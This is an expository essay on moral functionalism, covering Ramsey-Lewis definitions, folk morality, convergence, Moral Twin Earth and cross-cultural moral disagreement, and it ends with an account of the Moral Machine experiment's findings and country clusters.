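# Cross-cultural variation in moral judgment and the assumption of one shared folk morality

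## What moral functionalism is and where the shared theory enters

Moral functionalism is the view that a moral word such as "right" or "wrong" gets its meaning from its place in a theory that ordinary people already accept, and refers to whatever property plays that word's role in the theory. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit set out the view in a 1995 article. They modeled it on functionalism about the mind, on which "pain" means, roughly, the state that injury causes and that makes people wince and pull away. Van Roojen (1995) explained in a review of the article that their opponents were the non-cognitivists, who think that moral sentences express attitudes rather than beliefs. Jackson and Pettit wanted moral sentences to have ordinary factual content, while still explaining why moral belief has a special connection with motivation.

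Moral functionalism holds that "wrong" means whatever plays the wrongness role in our common moral theory, which leaves the word's meaning in question if there is no common theory. Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, treat this as a real possibility. They write that whether two speakers mean the same thing by "morally right" is an open empirical question, to be investigated much as dictionary-makers do fieldwork on a foreign language. The answer depends on what people in different places believe and on how much agreement the functionalist's method needs before it yields a definite meaning.

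### Folk morality

Jackson and Pettit call the theory folk morality. It is a theory only in a loose sense, since nobody has ever written it down. It consists of ordinary people's beliefs about right and wrong, their habits of moral reasoning, and the links from these to motivation. In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism*, 2006), Jackson included whatever a person must master to have a sense of right and wrong and to take part in debates about what ought to be done.

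The theory has three kinds of clause. Input clauses apply moral labels to things described without moral words. For example, killing is typically wrong, inflicting suffering is bad, and telling the truth is very often what one ought to do. Internal role clauses connect one moral label with another. Jackson and Pettit first suggest that an agent ought to take the best option available, but they concede that many people reject this because the best option may ask too much. Those people probably still accept that the best option is always permissible, which is also an internal role clause. Output clauses connect moral belief with conduct. For example, people who believe that they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians. Philosophers dispute how tight this connection is. Some think that nobody can believe an act obligatory without being at least inclined to do it, while others see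 only a frequent tendency.

Jackson and Pettit take it as obvious that folk morality exists. In one sense it is, since people have opinions about which acts are wrong, they reason with those opinions, and the opinions affect what they do. But everyone could have a morality without sharing the same one, and a single definition of "right" for everyone requires their moralities to have a lot in common.

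### Turning a theory into a definition

Defining moral words from folk morality soon becomes circular, because the clauses for "wrong" contain "ought", the clauses for "ought" contain "best", and so on. The way out is a general method for defining terms, which David Lewis developed from a device of the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis 1972) introduces the method with a murder story. A detective tells the company in the drawing room that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names, but they can follow the story without being given definitions. The detective could have told the same story without the names, beginning "There are three people such that ...", and that version is the story's Ramsey sentence. If the story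 turns out to be true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

The same procedure works on a moral theory. Here is a toy one, with two moral words and one clause of each kind:

1. Killing is typically wrong.
2. No act is both right and wrong.
3. People who believe that an act is right tend to do it.

Join the clauses into one long sentence. Then take out "right" and "wrong" wherever they occur and put the variables x₁ and x₂ in their places. The result, T(x₁, x₂) for short, is this:

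Killing typically has x₂, no act has both x₁ and x₂, and people who believe that an act has x₁ tend to do it.

As it stands this is neither true nor false, any more than "she is taller than him" is when nobody in particular is meant. It becomes a claim once the variables have something to bind them:

(∃x₁)(∃x₂) T(x₁, x₂)

In English: there are two properties such that killing typically has the second, no act has both, and people who believe that an act has the first tend to do it. To replace the moral words with variables and to assert in this way that there are properties standing in the stated relations is to Ramsify the theory. No moral word is left, so a reader with no moral concepts at all could understand the result. And now a definition is easy to give. An act y is right if and only if

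(∃x₁)(∃x₂) [y has x₁ & T(x₁, x₂)]

The definition of "wrong" uses "y has x₂" instead. The definitions are no longer circular, because the theory defines both words together and neither appears on the right-hand side.

Jackson and Pettit's own definition differs only in size. Let T be the whole of folk morality, with n moral words in it, and let "right" occupy the i-th place. Then y is right if and only if

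(∃x₁) ... (∃xₙ) [y has xᵢ & T(x₁, ..., xₙ)]

To be right, in other words, is to have the property that fills the rightness place in folk morality.

### One realizer, several, or none

A set of properties that makes the Ramsified theory true, or near enough true, is a realizer of the theory. The toy theory has at least two realizers. The first is "adds to total happiness" for x₁ and "takes away from total happiness" for x₂. Killing typically takes away from total happiness, no act does both on balance, and people who think that an act will add to total happiness have some tendency to do it. The second is "benefits the agent and harms nobody" for x₁ and "harms somebody" for x₂. Killing harms somebody, no act can have both properties, and people are very ready to do what they think will benefit them without harming anybody. The second pair fits clause 3 rather better than the first.

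A vaccination campaign that saves thousands of lives and injures three people adds to total happiness, so it has a property that can fill the "right" place. It also harms somebody, so it has a property that can fill the "wrong" place. Read literally, the definitions make the campaign both right and wrong, which clause 2 of the theory behind them forbids. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy guards against this by adding a clause that exactly one set of properties satisfies the theory.

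If more than one set does, Lewis holds that the terms name nothing. Suppose that Green, White and Scarlet fit the detective's story as well as Plum, Peacock and Mustard do. Then "X" names nobody, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, had already considered letting such a term name a member of an arbitrarily chosen realizer. He rejected the idea because we seem to understand the terms of a true theory without making any such choice.

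A theory can also have no realizer, in which case its terms, like "the moon of Venus", refer to nothing. Jackson and Pettit say this could happen to "right" if someone insisted on an output clause under which believing that an act is right entails desiring that somebody do it. If no property of acts is such that merely believing in its presence guarantees a desire, nothing is right. They prefer to drop the clause and keep the word, as people did when physicists split the atom and they gave up the clause that atoms are unsplittable. Lewis likewise allows a theory's terms to name whatever comes nearest to fitting it, provided that it comes near enough and nothing else comes equally near. If a detective puts Y in the attic at 11:17 when the right time was 11:37, his story is strictly true of no one, but it is clear enough whom he is talking about.

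Lewis's 1970 paper makes the general point that a stronger theory is less likely to have several realizers and more likely to have none. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, used this point against Jackson, whose definitions assume that exactly one sequence of properties satisfies folk morality. Williamson objected that if folk morality is weak enough to guarantee a realizer, it may be weak enough to have more than one. This matters once communities disagree, because an obvious way to reach a theory that everybody accepts is to delete every clause that some community rejects, and each deletion weakens the theory.

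### Why the theory has to be shared

The logic doesn't require many people to hold the theory, since one could Ramsify the moral opinions of a single village or a single person. The requirement that people share it comes from the claim about meaning. Writing about words for mental states, Lewis admitted only platitudes that are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. He reasoned that the meanings of our words are common knowledge, so whatever gives them those meanings must be too. He proposed a cluster theory, which a set of states satisfies if it satisfies most of the platitudes, so a few of them can be false.

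Jackson and Pettit reach a similar conclusion about moral words by asking how people learn them. Parents point to examples of good and bad behaviour, show which features make the behaviour good or bad, and indicate what someone who thinks an act is wrong should do about it. A child who has mastered the input, internal role and output clauses has learned what the words mean, so two people share a meaning only to the extent that they have mastered similar clauses.

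Jackson and Pettit think that intending to mean the same thing is not enough to give speakers a shared moral meaning. Such an intention can fail, and between speakers of different languages it is usually absent. A typical speaker of Croatian has given no thought to English, and so does not intend "moralno dobro" to mean what English speakers mean by "morally good". Yet a Croatian and an Englishwoman ought to be able to disagree about mercy killing itself, rather than about two words. On the functionalist account, only the overlap between their moral theories can make that possible. Where the overlap is too small, Jackson and Pettit accept that some apparent disputes will be merely verbal.

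### The argument from debates over utilitarianism

The main argument for linking folk morality to the meanings of moral words starts from the way people argue about utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, counting everyone's happiness equally. Its critics point out that under utilitarianism there is nothing wrong as such with punishing a person known to be innocent, and that the theory cannot justify the special place we give to our own children. These are complaints about input clauses. Critics also object that utilitarianism requires people to do what is best however great the sacrifice, when surely less than the best is sometimes permissible. This objection concerns an internal role clause. Some critics also argue that no human being could live by the theory's impartial standard, which is a complaint about its output clauses.

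Utilitarians generally admit that their theory seems to clash with common sense, but they try to show that careful reflection removes the clash. Suppose they succeeded on every count, and everyone who thought the matter through came to agree with them about the innocent man, demanding sacrifices and motivation. Jackson and Pettit think utilitarianism would then have won, with nothing left to argue about. According to moral functionalism, this is because the utilitarians would have shown that their theory makes true the clauses that give moral words their meaning.

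This is convincing as a description of what moral philosophers do, but weaker as an argument about meaning. A philosopher could treat our judgments about the innocent man as evidence of what is right without supposing that they help to define "right". Jackson and Pettit ask what else would fix the meaning. They consider speakers' intentions, and also moral properties that only moral words can pick out, and find neither credible. But the philosophers whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Cornell realists hold that "good" refers to whatever property causally regulates our use of the word, whether or not our opinions describe that property correctly. Their proposal has well-known difficulties, but it means that rejecting the other two alternatives is not enough to establish the conclusion of the argument from debates.

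The argument also has a limited reach, because its evidence comes from people who already argue with one another. Jackson and Pettit cite the exchange between J. J. C. Smart and Bernard Williams, two philosophers who had much the same training and wrote in the same language. Smart and Williams unsurprisingly had common clauses to appeal to, but this leaves open whether a herder in Mongolia shares those clauses.

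### Mature folk morality

So far T has stood for current folk morality, which is poorly suited to that role. Some of it is inconsistent. Jackson and Pettit mention the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone acts in a way that kills one. People's first responses to different versions of the case often conflict, and no set of properties can satisfy an inconsistent theory. Some of current folk morality also embodies attitudes that people would be right to give up. Much of it is disputed, and the undisputed part is probably too thin to single out one set of properties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

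Jackson's solution is instead to Ramsify what he calls mature folk morality, the theory that folk morality would become after sustained debate and critical reflection. He has in mind something like John Rawls's procedure, in which people adjust general principles and judgments about particular cases until the two agree. Mature folk morality need never arrive. Robinson's *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan* quotes Jackson's description of it as where we would end up "should we keep at it consistently and not become extinct too soon". Jackson assumes that reflection would lead everyone to the same theory. Robinson doubts this, as does Yablo in *Red, Bitter, Best*.

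### Reading the theory off a text corpus

Anyone applying the method needs a source for the theory's clauses. One option is to collect truisms, but Robinson warns that people repeat many truisms, picked up from religion or popular philosophy, that play little part in how they use moral words. He describes an alternative, which is to observe how people apply moral words, withhold them and connect them with one another, and then work out what theory is implicit in that practice. He remarks that this would be a task for an army of linguists. Philosophers have usually described a case, consulted their own intuition as competent speakers about what to call it, and taken that intuition to represent everybody's. This shortcut is safe only if, in Robinson's phrase, "the folk speak as one".

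A corpus, or large collection of text, seems able to do the army's work. Text gathered from the web in many languages contains news reports and gossip in which people call acts cruel or fair, which bears on the input clauses. It contains arguments in which people move from "that was unjust" to "he ought to apologise", which bears on the internal role clauses. It also contains stories and confessions about what people did after deciding that something was wrong. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such text as a primary medium of cultural and moral transmission. There is also some evidence that the connections between moral notions can be recovered from text alone. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that language models trained only to predict text represent care, fairness, loyalty and three other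 moral notions as distinct but related.

Confessions report conduct, and people may write about acting on their principles more often than they act on them, so a corpus of confessions is a better guide to the input and internal role clauses than to the output clauses. The corpus also records present opinion, including popular philosophy, so anyone who wants to derive mature folk morality from it has to add the reflection.

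Even if this work were done for a corpus covering the whole world, with every clause listed beside the communities that accept it, it would still leave open what "wrong" refers to. One answer is that it refers to whatever plays the wrongness role in the common core, the clauses that all or nearly all communities accept. This gives everyone the same meaning if the core is rich enough to have a single realizer. Another answer is to Ramsify the majority view, which would supply many more clauses but would define "wrong" for some communities by clauses that they reject. Or the word may refer to nothing definite across the whole corpus, even if it has a good meaning within each community.

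## How much moral agreement the theory needs

Jackson openly assumes convergence, the outcome in which everyone reaches the same mature folk morality. In a passage of *From Metaphysics to Ethics* that Robinson quotes at length, he calls it "what I hope and believe is the truth of the matter". He thinks ordinary people expect it too: "it is part of current folk morality that convergence will or would occur". Otherwise, he suggests, people would hardly bother to argue about right and wrong. (Psychologists have since tested whether people do expect one right answer.)

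Expecting moral views to converge does not make them converge. If folk morality includes the claim that they will, and that claim is false, then no set of properties makes all of folk morality true, and the functionalist has to settle for a set that makes it near enough true.

Jackson allows that he may be wrong about convergence. In that case, he says, different groups would arrive at different mature folk moralities, and would mean different things by their moral words to the extent that those theories differ. His accounts of the moral properties would then describe "rightness for this, that, or the other moral community". A moral community is a group of people who would converge on one mature folk morality if they started from the present one. If T꜀ is the theory that community c would reach, the definition from the previous section becomes:

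y is right for c if and only if (∃x₁) ... (∃xₙ) [y has xᵢ & T꜀(x₁, ..., xₙ)]

People belong to the same moral community if they would reach the same moral views on reflection, wherever they live. A herder in Mongolia and an accountant in Glasgow might belong to the same community while the accountant's brother belongs to another. So disagreement between two countries today would not refute Jackson's assumption, and growing agreement between them over the decades would support it only if reflection was the cause.

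### The optimistic and the pessimistic reply

Jackson and Pettit return to the problem in their 2023 chapter. If people learn moral words by mastering the clauses of folk morality, it is unclear how they can share meanings when they disagree so much about the clauses. The optimistic reply is that they will agree on the key clauses after enough reflection. As evidence, Jackson and Pettit point out that moral philosophers keep giving talks and publishing books, which suggests that these philosophers see some chance of convincing people. This is weak support, because an author needs only to hope that some readers will be convinced, and the readers of a book on Kantian ethics don't represent people in general.

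Their chapter contains a better reason for optimism, although they offer it for another purpose. They suggest that moral thinking arose because people who live together have to balance their conflicting wants and cooperate. Every lasting community has had this problem, so one would expect every community's morality to contain clauses that help with it, and some of these clauses to be much the same everywhere.

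The pessimistic reply is that there may turn out to be several mature folk moralities that are each consistent and have many similar clauses. Jackson and Pettit think the similarities would let people from different communities disagree substantively on many issues. On other issues, their apparent agreements and disagreements would be in name only. They consider this a significant drawback, but one we may have to accept.

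They add that every account of moral language, not only moral functionalism, leaves it an empirical question whether the Croatian and the Englishwoman mean the same thing. An expressivist, who thinks moral words express attitudes, has to find out whether the two women's words express the same attitude. A follower of G. E. Moore, who thinks moral words pick out properties that no other words can describe, has to find out whether the women's words pick out the same property.

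Accounts of moral language differ in how much moral agreement people need in order to mean the same thing by "wrong". For the expressivist, a vegetarian and a butcher can mean the same thing however little they agree about what is wrong, provided that they use the word to express the same kind of disapproval. The Cornell realist Richard Boyd also leaves room for disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), his causal account lets speakers be seriously mistaken about what is good and still refer to the same property. On moral functionalism, however, people's moral opinions help to fix the meaning of moral words, so disagreement can by itself put the shared meaning at risk.

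The theory allows people to disagree about particular cases. Jackson and Pettit compare "wrong" with "poisonous". Competent speakers can disagree about which substances are poisonous, but they have to agree on what it takes for a substance to be poisonous. By the same standard, people who share the word "wrong" can disagree about which acts are wrong, but not about what it takes for an act to be wrong. This requirement may be demanding, because utilitarians and their critics seem to disagree about what it takes for an act to be wrong.

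### Robinson's objections

Robinson asks what follows if convergence fails, and he first worries about whose theory the functionalist should analyze. When philosophers' intuitions conflict, they can consult ordinary people, such as the passengers on a Melbourne tram, but those people's intuitions may conflict too. Many people also treat some of their moral opinions as fundamental. They will not give them up when somebody appeals to shared principles, and they act on them despite considerable obstacles. If these people are using "right" to describe acts, they seem to be describing different features of those acts.

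Robinson describes two people who disagree about euthanasia. One holds that human life is sacrosanct, so assisted voluntary euthanasia is always wrong. The other holds that right acts promote well-being and reduce suffering within limits set by a few core values, including autonomy, so euthanasia is often right. Each says that this is their concept of what is right. If no amount of reflection would bring them together, Jackson's fallback implies that they are not disagreeing at all. On this view, they are like two people who argue over whether players may punch the ball in "football" when one means Australian football and the other means soccer. Robinson thinks this is plainly the wrong account of the euthanasia dispute.

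A functionalist might hope that a shared commitment to critical reflection is enough to give the two disputants a common meaning. Robinson replies that they share this commitment only if they have similar ideas of what critical reflection is, and Jackson himself concedes that its details are "a matter of considerable debate". Even a sincere commitment to the results of reflection may not override what people now believe, just as an author who writes in a preface that the book surely contains some false claims is still committed to each claim in it.

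There is also a gap between what some future community would mean by "right" and what we mean by it now. With a word like "water", the substance itself fixes what the word refers to. Someone who thinks that water always puts out fire is mistaken, since magnesium burns underwater, but is still talking about the same substance as everybody else. Robinson finds nothing in Jackson's account that could similarly fix what moral words refer to as opinions change. He also notices that Jackson elsewhere says moral debate is made possible by principles people accept now, such as that it would betray a friend not to testify for him. If present principles supply the common ground, it is hard to see how a future theory could settle what the debate is about.

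Robinson then argues by dilemma:

1. Suppose that reflection would leave several moral communities, each with its own mature folk morality and its own meaning for "right".
2. Either each present speaker belongs determinately to one of these communities, or typical speakers do not.
3. If each speaker does, two people who argue today really disagree only when they belong to the same community. Nobody knows what the communities are or who belongs to which, so nobody can tell whether any particular moral argument is real.
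4. If typical speakers do not, there are two possibilities. Their present judgments may fix what they mean, which leaves mature folk morality with nothing to do. Or their words may be vague on exactly those matters that divide the future communities.
5. Those matters probably include the ones on which people disagree most deeply now.

A determined functionalist could accept step 3, since Jackson and Pettit already hold that sameness of meaning is an open question. The vagueness in step 4 is harder to accept. If "wrong" were vague about euthanasia, it could still apply definitely to murder for money, but there would be no fact about whether euthanasia is wrong, and neither side of that dispute believes this.

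Another difficulty for the fallback is that, as Robinson points out, moral communities become smaller and more numerous as reflection leaves more questions open and as people's answers to one question become a worse guide to their answers to the others. Ten open yes-or-no questions produce two communities if the answers come in two fixed packages, but up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, if the answers are independent of one another. With 33 open questions and independent answers, there can be 2³³ communities, about 8.6 billion, which is more than the number of people alive, so "right for my community" would amount to "right for me".

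The number grows so fast because Jackson defines a moral community by convergence on a single theory, so one lasting difference is enough to split it. The 2023 chapter suggests that the number might grow more slowly, because two theories that differ on one question out of 33 are very similar, and the same set of properties might come nearest to satisfying both.

### Moral Twin Earth

The best-known argument that moral functionalism gets disagreement wrong derives from a thought experiment that Richard Hare published in 1952. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare imagined groups of speakers who all use "good" to commend but apply it to different people and actions, by criteria that hardly overlap. He thought they would still disagree with one another, and concluded that the primary function of "good" is not to describe.

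Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons turned this into the story of Moral Twin Earth, and first used it against Boyd. Horgan and Timmons (2009), in *Analytical Moral Functionalism Meets Moral Twin Earth*, direct it at Jackson's view. Elliott and Isserow, in *Moral Kombat*, retell the argument with two characters from a video game, Sonya from Earth and Kano from another world. People in both places use "right" and "good" when they reason about well-being, usually act accordingly, and give these considerations great importance. But Earth's folk morality is, let us suppose, broadly consequentialist, which means that it ranks acts by their results. The folk morality of Kano's world is more deontological, which means that it gives a larger place to duties and prohibitions that hold whatever the results. Sonya says that giving to charity is obligatory, and Kano says that it is not. The argument goes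 as follows:

1. One property, F, best fills the "obligatory" role in Earth's folk morality. A different property, G, best fills it in the folk morality of Kano's world.
2. If moral functionalism is true, Sonya is saying that giving to charity has F, and Kano is saying that it lacks G.
3. Both statements can be true, so Sonya and Kano are talking past each other.
4. But they are obviously disagreeing.
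5. So moral functionalism is false.

Elliott and Isserow accept the first two steps for the sake of argument and attack the third, which assumes that people disagree only if they mean the same things by their words. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) had already pointed out that writers on moral language often infer from two speakers' genuine disagreement that they mean the same things.

Two of Elliott and Isserow's examples show what is wrong with it. In one, Kano says it is fine to torture conscious beings for fun, but "conscious" in his language means "able to speak". Sonya has misunderstood him, but they still disagree, because he thinks it is fine to torture people for fun and she does not. In the other, Kano has told Sonya that their match will start when it next rains. He sees storm clouds in the east and says the match will begin soon. Sonya answers that the wind is blowing from the west.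 Both remarks could be true, yet she is disagreeing with him, because she thinks the wind will carry the clouds away.

The charity dispute works similarly. Sonya believes that moral obligations normally give people weighty reasons to act, and that giving to charity is obligatory. She infers that there are usually especially weighty reasons, apart from self-interest, to give to charity. Kano denies this because he thinks that the weighty reasons come from what his own people call obligations, and that giving to charity is not one of these. They therefore contradict each other about a conclusion that contains no moral word from either language.

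Horgan and Timmons also charge that moral functionalism leaves anyone with a different folk morality unable to possess our moral concepts. This second charge is easier to answer, because Sonya can understand Kano's theory in its Ramsified form, and could even state it in English, without believing any of it.

### Whether a single referent survives

Elliott and Isserow show that people can still disagree when they mean different things by a word. They do not try to show that "obligatory" has one referent, since they grant for the sake of argument that no property best fills the role in both theories. Sonya's word still refers to F and Kano's to G. Someone who knew everything about F and G would find that Sonya and Kano had both spoken truly, but the two would still disagree about whether there are weighty reasons to give to charity. Anyone who hoped to define "wrong" from a worldwide corpus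 would likewise find that people disagree with one another but share no single definition of the word.

This way of preserving disagreement may also be limited, because "reason" may get its meaning from a folk theory too, and Kano's people may have a different one. Elliott and Isserow answer that if the two theories are tied to the non-normative world in similar ways but classify acts differently, they will probably make conflicting claims about that world. But people may disagree about an act while agreeing on every non-normative fact, including what everyone wants and what moves them. Explaining that disagreement seems to require a conflict of attitudes as well as beliefs. Elliott and Isserow regard such explanations as compatible with theirs, and Robinson bases his own view on one. He thinks rival concepts of rightness compete for the same role in guiding people's attitudes, emotions and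 conduct.

Moral terms could still have the same referents across actual communities if the first step of the argument is false of those communities. The more alike two folk moralities are, the more likely it is that one property comes closest to filling the "obligatory" role in both. But as folk moralities become less alike, their adherents seem less like they are disagreeing. Elliott and Isserow imagine people who call an act "right" only if it involves vigorous exercise and who expect "obligatory" acts to promote fat loss; we would conclude that they were talking about fitness. It is not obvious that any two folk moralities are different enough to have different referents, yet similar enough for the dispute to look moral.

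Moral functionalism needs one set of properties that realizes every community's mature folk morality well enough, and better than any other set does. Communities don't all have to accept the same clauses.

Agreement about the general purpose of morality would not guarantee that a moral word refers to a single family of properties. *The Revenge of Moral Twin Earth* (2023) considers the proposal that the two communities' moral words are tied to one higher-order property, such as the satisfaction of important human needs. A society that follows rules chosen to maximize happiness might satisfy those needs fully, and so might one that follows a list of basic duties, such as keeping promises and making amends. Similarly, people in the Americas once lived well on potatoes, corn, quinoa and game, while people in Southeast Asia lived well on rice, fish and greens. If two families of properties fill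 the role equally well, then by Lewis's rule the word refers to neither. The functionalist would have to find another clause that favours one of them, or let "right" refer to the higher-order property itself.

### Disagreement about the facts

Much moral disagreement is compatible with a shared meaning because it comes from different beliefs about nonmoral matters. Robinson, in *Reflections on Moral Disagreement, Relativism, and Skepticism About Rules*, gives the example of two people who disagree about how to dispose of an estate because they have different opinions about what a lost will probably said. Both may accept that one ought to carry out the wishes of the dead. If so, they are applying the same clause to different supposed facts, and the functionalist Ramsifies the same theory for both. Disputes about the death penalty are similar when they depend on disagreement about its effects.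 Different circumstances can also produce different verdicts, so two societies could accept the same basic principles yet judge polygamy differently.

The disagreements that matter are fundamental ones, which would remain even if both sides knew all the relevant facts, reasoned well and were impartial. Brandt, a philosopher who did his own fieldwork among the Hopi of the American Southwest, thought he had found one. Doris and Stich (2005) describe the case in *Empirical Perspectives on Ethics*. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. One informant told Brandt that nobody objected. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, but the Hopi did not think animals were insensitive to pain or rewarded in an afterlife, and they regarded animals as closer to human beings than white Americans did.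 He concluded that the two groups had a basic difference of attitude. He also warned that ethnography is too uncertain to allow much confidence in this conclusion, and he could rule out only the explanations he thought to ask about.

In 2008, John Doris and Alexandra Plakias used research by social psychologists to argue that some moral disagreements do not come from disagreements about facts. Their main example is the "culture of honor" in the American South, where white people are more willing than Northerners to approve of violence in response to an insult. This difference is hard to attribute to Southerners missing some fact about insults. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Doris and his co-authors put the conclusion forward tentatively.

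Critics have tried to explain the examples away. Demetriou (2014), in *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?*, raises four objections to the theory of honor on which the argument draws. Robson (2022) argues that people's responses to another common example, in which a magistrate can calm a mob by punishing an innocent man, reveal partiality and other defects that ideal judges would not have. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, examines the claim that the usual explanations fail for the cross-cultural cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his paper in connection with the simple reply that the honor research does not show what Northerners and Southerners would think if they had worked hard to make their moral beliefs coherent.

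Nobody has run that experiment, and it would be hard to design because people also disagree about what counts as a defect in moral thinking. For example, some philosophers treat the influence of emotion as a distortion, while others think emotions help us see what matters. So there is no agreement on how many actual disagreements are fundamental.

Doris and Plakias argued against moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, but their conclusion would be a bigger problem for Jackson's assumption. A realist can say that one side of a permanent disagreement is wrong. On Jackson's fallback view, people who permanently disagree belong to separate moral communities, so there may be no common claim for one side to be wrong about.

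### Four kinds of difference

Two folk moralities can differ in their verdicts, the weight they give to moral considerations, the connections they draw between moral concepts, or their vocabulary. Each kind of difference affects the Ramsified theory differently, so we learn little from a finding that two communities "disagree about morality" until we know which kind it is.

Two communities may reach different verdicts on a particular case, such as whether children may play roughly with captive birds. The difference is harmless to the theory if it rests on different factual beliefs. A fundamental but isolated difference also matters little, since one set of properties can come nearest to satisfying both communities' moral theories despite a few errors in each. The danger increases as fundamental differences accumulate, and agreement on general principles does not remove it. Robinson argues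 that people may endorse the same principles while each insists that a correct understanding of "wrong" supports their own verdict. Neighbours who disagree about whether the gentle slope at the foot of a hill counts as "on the hill" can settle the matter by adopting a convention, but the parties to a moral dispute would not accept a convention as an answer.

A difference in weight, meaning how much a consideration counts, is a more serious problem for the theory than it looks. Suppose two communities agree that lying counts against an act and that sparing people grief counts in its favour. A certain lie involves one unit of dishonesty and spares a widow one and a half units of grief. A community that counts honesty double scores the lie at 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and calls it wrong, while one that counts the two equally scores it at 1.5 − 1 = +0.5 and calls it right. Both would list the same principles,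 but "right" picks out a different property in each community. Both could accept a theory that omits the weights, but it would have at least two realizers. If the weights are kept, there are two theories. A single property might be a good approximation for both communities only if their weights are close.

Communities can differ in how they connect moral notions. One may hold that whoever fails to do what is obligatory deserves blame, while another holds that an act can be obligatory without anyone being to blame for omitting it. "Killing is typically wrong" directly constrains only the property "wrong" refers to, but a clause that links obligation and blame constrains two properties at once. Changing that clause may therefore alter what both words refer to and, since the theory defines all its moral words together, what other moral words refer to. The dispute over whether one ought always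 to do what is best shows that a few differences of this sort are tolerable. A systematic difference would threaten the shared meaning even if the two communities agreed about most cases.

Differences in vocabulary are differences in which moral notions a community has. An extra notion need not cause trouble if it leaves the others unchanged. The serious case is a community with no notion that plays the role "wrong" plays for us, because its theory then has no variable to compare with ours. It can be hard to tell whether a community is like this. Robinson describes how we may waver between calling a foreign practice a strange morality, a religion, a political tradition, or an exaggerated concern with honor or etiquette, and he thinks there is sometimes no clear answer.

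People's words are also unreliable evidence of their moral notions. Robinson cites Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who says that he has done wrong and that it is no use trying to learn to do right, although the reader can tell that he did what he felt was right. Huck's word "right" does not express his own notion of what is right. Similarly, a community may have the notion of wrongness without a single word for it, and a word that the dictionary translates as "wrong" may mean something closer to "disloyal" or "unclean".

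## Dilemma experiments across countries

In a dilemma experiment, participants read a case described without moral words, are told what will happen under each option, and say what someone should do. Their answers bear on the input clauses of folk morality. The format also removes much of the disagreement about facts, since participants all read the same account of, for example, where a runaway trolley will go and whom it will kill.

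### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of such answers comes from the Moral Machine, a website that a team based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. Visitors decide who dies when a self-driving car's brakes fail. In one dilemma, the car will either kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers, who are a man, a woman and a boy. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The site was available in ten languages.

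The dilemmas test nine factors. Six concern the victims: whether they are humans or pets, how many there are, and their age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three concern the situation: whether the car must swerve to save a group, whether the group is inside the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. Each session has 13 dilemmas. Two focus on each victim factor and one is completely random, while the site varies the situational factors throughout. There are about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone sees the same one twice.

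Random variation lets the researchers isolate one factor by averaging over the rest. Their measure is the average marginal component effect. To compute it for age, Awad and colleagues split each dilemma into two records, one for each group of potential victims, and score a record 1 if the player spared that group and 0 if not. Then:

effect of youth = (share of young groups spared) − (share of elderly groups spared)

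"The Moral Machine experiment" reweights its records because the site showed some combinations more often than others, and it drops comparisons that make no sense, such as those that would need a passenger to jaywalk. Worldwide, the effect of youth is 0.49. Every dilemma about age set a younger group against an older one, so if players spared the younger group with frequency p, the effect is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. For an effect of 0.49, p is about 0.745, so players spared the younger group roughly three times in four. The effect of staying on course is only 0.06, which means that players preferred it 53% of the time.

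The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. Almost half a million players filled in a survey about themselves, and none of the six characteristics it covered, such as sex, income and religiosity, divided them into groups with opposite preferences. Men favoured saving women, for example, though less strongly than women did. Researchers also compare language models with the human averages, as in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026).

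### Three clusters of countries

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 with at least 100 respondents and computed the nine effects for each. They then standardised the effects, replacing each country's effect x on a given factor with

z = (x − μ) / σ

where μ is the average of the country effects on that factor and σ is their standard deviation. A clustering program started with every country on its own and repeatedly merged the groups that were most alike. Three large clusters emerged. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan and other countries of the Far East together with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contains Latin American countries, France, and some territories that France once ruled.

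The clusters are probably not an artefact of translation, because they also appeared when the researchers used only answers from people who had looked at the pictures without opening the written description. They also partly match established cultural groups. When Awad and colleagues divided the countries into nine clusters and paired these with nine such groups, about 54% of the countries fell into the matching group, far more than when they assigned countries at random.

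Compared with the rest, the Eastern countries show a weaker preference for the young and for people of high status, and the Southern countries a stronger one. The Southern countries also favour women and the fit more strongly, and humans over pets less strongly. These comparisons use standardised scores, which give a country's position relative to the average country. A country with a strong preference for the young gets a negative score if the average preference is stronger still. A negative score therefore doesn't mean that the Eastern countries prefer to save the old or that the Southern countries prefer to save pets.

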